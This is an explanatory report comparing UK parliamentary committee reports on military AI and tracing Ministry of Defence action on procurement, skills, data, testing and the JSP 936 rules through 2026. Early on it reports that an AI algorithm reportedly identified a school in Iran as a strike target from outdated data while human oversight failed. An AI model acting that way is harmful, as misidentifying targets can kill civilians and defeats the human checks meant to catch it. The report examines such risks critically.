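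Soare was right that delay does harm, and an inquiry into failed projects will never find that harm. But she and Black were partly talking about different risks. If a prototype fails in a trial, the MOD loses some money and may learn something, but people may die if a system misidentifies a target in use. Spiral development reduces the first risk, because early versions are cheap to abandon, but it could increase the second if the armed forces rely on an early version before engineers have found its faults.

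The committee wanted officials to feel able to "take calculated risks" and learn from failures, but did not distinguish between these cases. The distinction matters in cases like the recent American strike on a school in Iran. According to Cole and Wilkinson, an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from outdated data, and human oversight failed to catch the error.

### The government's reply and the Strategic Defence Review

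The committee published the government's reply on 4 April 2025, nearly three months after its own report. Parliament's online entry for the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) records its title and date. The committee's notice, carried by BATTLESPACE Updates' *PARLIAMENTARY QUESTIONS* (2025), summarises the committee's view of Ukraine in the original report. Neither indicates which recommendations ministers accepted, deferred or refused. The MOD's later decisions show how far it moved towards the committee's position, but not whether the committee influenced them.

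The SDR appeared in June 2025. The Ministry of Defence has since said that the review recognises that innovations in AI and digital warfare will be key to making the armed forces "stronger and safer". One of the review's authors told a parliamentary committee that the government had accepted all 62 recommendations, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He added that he and his colleagues had received feedback only once, at a meeting with the officials responsible for carrying out the review. Accepting the review committed ministers to its recommendations, but the Commons committee had also asked for an AI plan with specific actions and a way to measure them.

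### What the MOD had done by December 2026

On 10 June 2026, 17 months after the committee's report, the Ministry of Defence came closest to producing the action plan the committee wanted. In a letter to all staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), its leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI". Each area of defence would respond with its own implementation and action plans. The leaders wanted "specific, measurable lines of effort" and said they would set out what they would do and by when.

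The letter also listed 22 actions but set a deadline for only one, encouraging all personnel to use AI and take up existing training within a year. Several others began with phrases such as "aim to" or "look to". A year after the SDR, the MOD's leaders had accepted the need for measurable plans but were still promising to write them.

On leadership, the MOD went part of the way. The Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton, signed the letter, but so did the defence secretary and three other senior figures, and it did not put him in charge of the transformation. The letter introduced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, known as Taskforce RAID, to get AI to the front line faster. Its four areas of work were:

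- combining intelligence from many sources;
- understanding the electromagnetic environment, where forces jam and detect each other's signals;
- automating parts of military planning;
- operating swarms of uncrewed systems.

This gives the MOD a much clearer list of priorities than the committee found in 2024, although the list covers only some of the ways defence might use AI.

Much of the power over purchasing went to a new National Armaments Director, a post the government announced on 17 December 2024, the day the committee agreed its report. Westminster Brief's *National Armaments Director* reports that an MP said in a June 2025 debate that the director would be responsible for all defence procurement, digital technology and research. Rupert Pearce, who held the post, also signed the letter. The committee had wanted a military officer to lead the change, but the director, who controls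 the contracts, may have at least as much influence over how quickly AI reaches the forces.

The SDR set deadlines for spiral development, and ministers repeated them in September 2025. Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that covers parliamentary papers, quotes a letter in which John Healey, then defence secretary, and Jonathan Reynolds set out the three targets. The MOD would sign contracts for major platforms within two years, make spiral and modular upgrades within one, and exploit commercial technology within three months. These targets are more precise than anything in the 2022 strategy. But the target for major platforms covers only the time to award a contract, so the MOD could meet it and still wait years for delivery.

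The government took longer to settle the funding. In June 2026 the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, criticised the delay to the Defence Investment Plan, which sets out what the MOD will buy. According to a summary of the committee's *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026), the delay had undermined modernisation and harmed the defence industry, particularly smaller companies. Cole and Wilkinson report that the plan, when it appeared, allocated more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. The Defence Committee had asked for this sort of signal to industry, though some of the money may not go on AI.

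Small companies have also begun to benefit from a separate £180 million programme, which makes the government an early customer for British AI firms and lets them keep the intellectual property they create. The first two awards came on 2 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). One was a £3.1 million defence contract for Arondite, a company with 80 staff. Arondite's work, which supports Taskforce RAID, will extend a platform already used by the Royal Navy and two other formations so that they can change AI models without replacing the underlying systems.

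Like the scaling fund, this programme builds on software already in military use. But it pays for research and development across government, whereas the committee wanted a dedicated fund inside the MOD's procurement budget to bring successful prototypes into wide use. The June letter promised a "clear pipeline" for making successful local experiments available across defence, but attached no money to it.

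The UK's clearest progress with allies has been outside AUKUS. The Defence Committee opened an inquiry into AUKUS on 2 April 2025 and asked whether the scope, funding, objectives and delivery of the partnership's technology strand were clear enough. On 24 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made the UK the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. On 22 September he announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States.

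Both agreements could help British forces adopt AI faster, but neither is the three-way research programme the committee recommended. The American agreement may also deepen a dependence that worries some British policymakers. Cole and Wilkinson report fears in Westminster of a "kill switch" and warn that rapid investment without mandatory testing and other safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

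In November 2026 a freedom of information request revealed that the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to check what the software produces, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). This concerns office work and is weak evidence about progress at the front line, but it is a poor start for a ministry that has promised to measure how well it adopts AI.

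## Where the two reports agree and where they pull apart

Both committees accused the MOD of falling short of its own claims. According to Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), the Lords found that the MOD's claim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". The MPs complained of a say-do gap, and Computer Weekly presented the two criticisms together in its coverage of the Commons report. The Lords' evidence was mostly about whether the MOD was "safe" and "responsible", while the MPs' evidence was about whether it was "ambitious".

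Both criticisms can be true, because the MOD could be slow to adopt AI and still lack agreed standards for testing it. The committees also wanted similar things on pay, procurement, data and published figures, but they differed over how much proof a system needs before troops use it.

### Pay, procurement, data and published figures

| Subject | Lords' demand | Reply to the Lords, February 2024 | Commons' demand | MOD evidence to MPs, March 2024 | Position in 2026 |
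|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and recruitment | New pay scales or secondments from industry | The public sector may be unable to match private pay; the MOD will explore allowances | A map of skills shortages, careers for specialists, easier moves in and out of defence | A new pay framework offers the median private sector rate | MOD promises retention measures, career paths and secondments; specialists remain scarce |
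| Procurement | An independent committee to overhaul AI purchasing | Ministers will consider outside expertise, possibly an independent body | Simpler competitions; routine consideration of AI in every purchase | A new procurement model will bring faster, step-by-step development | MOD will "look to create" a fast, modular model; no mention of an independent committee |
| Data | More resources, sharing with allies, audit and certification of datasets | Work under way on sharing, ownership and inspection | A progress report by July 2025; easier access for small companies | A Secret-level cloud has been running since early 2023 | MOD is still working to connect its data; no sign of the report among the inquiry's publications |
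| Published figures | Annual figures for spending on AI | AI spending is hard to separate from other costs | Measures comparing the UK sector with those of other countries | AI is spread across defence and its results are hard to measure | MOD plans assessments of military AI, but has not promised to publish spending |

The Lords estimated that MOD salaries were about half those in commercial companies. The House of Commons Defence Committee quoted Sir Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies, who had told the Lords about "ludicrous salaries" for civil service technology jobs. But the MPs concentrated on careers and did not ask for new pay scales. Edward Stringer had told them that the forces could not recruit a 16-year-old and expect them to serve for 20 years on military pay while becoming a global expert in AI. Toby Breckon, a professor of computer vision at Durham University, wrote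 that his graduates often took well-paid jobs elsewhere, with flexible hours and freedom to publish their research.

Ministers and officials gave the two committees different impressions of whether government can compete on pay. In February 2024 the UK Government conceded to the Lords that it might be unable to compete directly with private employers on pay. A month later Paul Lincoln told the MPs that a new framework for data, digital and technology staff offered the median private sector rate, which gave some middle-ranking and senior civil servants up to £18,000 a year more. Both statements may be true, because the framework covers digital work in general and the best AI specialists probably earn well above the median.

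The Ministry of Defence appointed a lead official for AI talent and skills in June 2024, as it had promised the Lords. Even so, its *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) identifies a shortage of suitably qualified staff as the biggest obstacle to using AI responsibly. For details of training and guidance, it refers readers to three pages of the government's reply to the MPs. Training existing staff will help, but it does not address the Lords' complaint about pay.

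The two committees appear to disagree about procurement. The Lords wanted the MOD to specify a system's objectives in advance, set clear criteria, and keep monitoring and enforcing them after deployment. They also wanted developers to support their products for as long as the armed forces used them. The MPs heard that the MOD already specified too many technical requirements too early, which discouraged companies from finding their own solutions.

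Keith Dear's suggestion to the MPs could satisfy both. He wanted the MOD to "contract for outcomes", which means stating the effect it wants and leaving the design to the supplier. For example, a contract could set a maximum error rate for telling tanks from tractors without specifying the software. Officials would have a firm standard to enforce, and developers would be free to improve the product.

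Both committees thought the MOD handled data poorly, but they worried about different problems. The Lords feared that poor or biased training data would make weapons unreliable, and that the MOD might be unable to inspect the data behind a model it had bought. The MPs were more concerned that small companies could not access defence data. They wanted faster security clearance and more synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). Simon Harwood of Leonardo told them that synthetic data was useful only if it was good enough, so easier access would not remove the need for the checks the Lords wanted.

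The MPs asked for a report by July 2025 on the four outcomes the MOD had aimed to achieve by that year under its 2021 data strategy. The Defence Committee closed its inquiry on 3 September 2025, and it lists its own report and the government's April 2025 reply among the inquiry's publications, but no progress report. The MOD may have sent the information some other way, but the MPs did not get a public account that outsiders could use to check the strategy's results.

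The first of the four outcomes was for the Ministry of Defence (MOD) to organise and integrate data so that people and machines could use it. In June 2026 the MOD's leaders were still promising to integrate personnel databases, financial data and office software, so it had probably not fully met that aim. It had made more progress on computing. In October 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard said Google had a contract to provide Secret-level cloud services for at least five years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025).

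The two committees asked for different figures. Annual spending would show how much the MOD puts into AI, and an international comparison would show whether the British industry was keeping up. Ministers told the Lords that total spending was hard to calculate because AI is usually one component of a larger system, and compared the task to valuing the AI in a smartphone.

This is a good reason to distrust a single precise total, but not a reason to publish nothing. Ministers also told the Lords that they planned to make AI a separate category in the MOD's purchasing records, which would at least identify contracts mainly for AI. Without such figures, even basic questions are hard to answer. When Emma Lewell-Buck asked whether the £4.5 billion drone budget was all for AI, James Cartlidge answered "absolutely not", but did not say how much of it was.

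In their June 2026 letter, the MOD's leaders described the UK as well placed to lead military AI in Europe and NATO, second only to the United States among allies. They promised to regularly assess the MOD's capability alongside that of its partners and adversaries. The assessments could help commanders, but they would compare armed forces rather than industries, and the letter included no promise to publish them.

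### Testing and the case for speed

The Lords accepted that engineers may never be able to test an autonomous weapon against every situation it could face. They therefore wanted testing standards that covered data quality, how people and machines work together, transparency and resilience. They said that only systems reliable and predictable enough for their setting should enter use. They also wanted the MOD to compare autonomous weapons with human-operated ones, which make mistakes too, and to arrange regular independent audits.

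Ministers agreed that testing must be rigorous. They said the MOD already had robust procedures and would update its standards "as necessary", but set no deadline. They also agreed to look at how people and AI perform together, as well as how the software performs alone.

The MPs wanted the MOD to adopt the technology industry's habit of failing fast, and to improve cheaper, disposable equipment on shorter timelines. Cartlidge told them about a British company that had sent drones to Ukraine, received feedback and returned improved versions "within days". This shows why the armed forces want speed, but he did not explain how anyone had checked the improved drones.

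The MPs did not ask the MOD to field untested weapons, and the Lords did not oppose regular updates. But testing takes time, and the delay matters more when an enemy changes its tactics every few weeks.

AI also makes the checks harder. With ordinary software, engineers can usually specify what each part should do and test the code against that. A trained model learns patterns from data, so engineers often cannot describe its behaviour in the same detail. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), the MOD's regulator for military flying, warned that such differences could create safety risks that are hard to quantify.

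The authority did not think it could yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. For example, conventional software could stop a drone from attacking outside an area its operator had chosen, whatever the AI recommended. Engineers could then change the AI more often without relying on it for every safeguard.

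### An illustrative example: 17 updates a year

Suppose a company updates a drone's targeting software every three weeks, or about 17 times a year. Each time, engineers must decide whether to retest the drone, and lawyers must decide whether it needs a new Article 36 review.

Under the government's rule, a material change to the weapon calls for a new legal review. The government also told the Lords that engineers must retest a model if they substantially update or retrain it, which they may need to do when the armed forces use it for a new purpose or in a new environment. A year's releases might divide as follows:

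- Ten releases fix faults in the display or improve battery management, without affecting how the drone finds or selects targets. Engineers could check these quickly, and they would probably not need a new legal review.
- Five releases retrain the recognition model because the enemy has changed its camouflage. Engineers would need to retest the drone. Lawyers would review it again only if they considered the change material, and the MOD gave the Lords no threshold for deciding that.
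- Two releases change what the weapon does. One adds a new type of target, and the other allows the drone to continue an attack after losing contact with its operator. Both would need full testing and almost certainly a new legal review.

Suppose, again for illustration, that full testing and review take six weeks. One team doing this for all 17 releases in turn would need 102 weeks to get through a year's updates. Doing it for only the last seven would take 42 weeks, so the team could just about keep up. But each of these updates would reach the troops six weeks late, and by then the enemy might have changed its camouflage again.

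The five retrained models are the hardest cases because they are both urgent and potentially dangerous. A retrained model may defeat new camouflage, which a faster display does little to address, but it may also start to misidentify civilian lorries as military ones. Delay is risky too, because the old model stays in use and may also be making mistakes.

Faster testing tools would help most with the retrained models. If automated tests cut the work on each one from six weeks to one, and lawyers agreed in advance which kinds of retraining were not material, the seven releases would need 17 weeks instead of 42. The five retrained models would then arrive within the three-week cycle. In June 2026 the MOD's leaders promised to work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, to "explore" tools that could rapidly evaluate any model for any task, but they did not say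 when such tools would be ready.

Automated tests would still cover only the situations engineers had thought to include. They also could not show whether a drone's operators understood how the latest software differed from the version they had trained on. If the company changed the software every three weeks, operators might need training almost as often.

Ten updates that are minor on their own might together produce a very different weapon. The MOD could catch this by comparing each release with the last version its lawyers reviewed, rather than with the release before it.

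Better tools could therefore reconcile the two committees' aims for most of the 17 updates, but an update that changes what a weapon may attack or whether a person can stop it would still need a slower decision.

### JSP 936 as a test case

The Ministry of Defence's main attempt to combine speed with safeguards is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), its internal rules for developing and using AI. Ministers had told the Lords to expect the rules in early 2024, but the ministry didn't publish them until November. They apply to every defence project that includes AI, including logistics and personnel systems as well as weapons.

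Each part of the MOD, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers oversee training and ensure staff have a way to escalate serious concerns. Each must also submit an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. Project teams and technical experts, not these officers, remain responsible for testing and certifying individual systems.

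Who approves a use depends on its level of risk. Staff deal with risks at the lowest appropriate level, and the people responsible for a project refer more significant ones upwards. Novel, higher-risk or contentious uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers. In the example, a project team could probably approve the new drone display, while a minister might have to consider the release that allowed attacks without contact with the operator.

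The Lords asked the government to explain how it would put its five ethical principles into practice. JSP 936 goes a long way towards this, because it assigns duties to named people and requires them to keep evidence. But the MOD called it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that could not yet meet the requirements should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

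The annual statements also fall short of the independent audits the Lords wanted for AI weapons, because the senior officers report on their own organisations. Outsiders cannot easily judge the risk assessments either. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for users of the MOD's AI ethics cards, describes the ethical risk toolkit in the second part of JSP 936 as unavailable to the general public.

The rules do not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. The MOD reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. It considers an idea much more likely to be achievable responsibly than to be wrong in every form. Developers can therefore explore new weapons without an early ban, but the public has to rely heavily on the MOD's later assessments.

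The MPs had almost the opposite complaint, that JSP 936 gave detailed guidance on managing risk but made "little mention of pace". They saw little sign in the new rules of the cultural shift the MOD had promised when it adopted spiral development.

The MPs' criticism was slightly harsh. In the cover note, the MOD urged staff to adopt AI "at pace", learn by doing and avoid accidentally hampering research. But general encouragement does not tell an official how quickly to approve an update, so the MPs had reason to doubt that the rules would change people's behaviour.

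The MOD has since argued that clear rules speed up adoption. In its October 2025 document, it reported that JSP 936 had given project teams more confidence and helped companies understand what the department expected. This is plausible because a supplier that knows what evidence it will need can collect it from the start. However, the MOD has not published approval times from before and after the rules, so nobody outside the department can tell how much time they save.

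There is better evidence that staff are using the rules. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed the MOD's ethics panel on their early efforts in May 2024, six months before publication. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) include a reminder that responsible AI "is not free" and needs money for training, skills and technical checks. By October 2025 more than half of the MOD's component organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, and several had changed their own policies.

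Suppliers are also adapting. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook that follows the structure of JSP 936 and covers checking defence AI. Companies do not have to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, but many have people in similar roles.

The MOD described its work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". It was still turning the general policy into guidance for particular uses, and wanted more consistent contract terms. The shortage of specialists makes both committees' aims harder to achieve, because the MOD needs many of the same skills to improve a model and to test it. If it cannot hire enough specialists, faster development may leave fewer to check the results.

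The MOD committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026. In June 2026 its leaders promised to develop its legal and ethical framework for AI, but they gave no date and did not say whether this would mean revising JSP 936.
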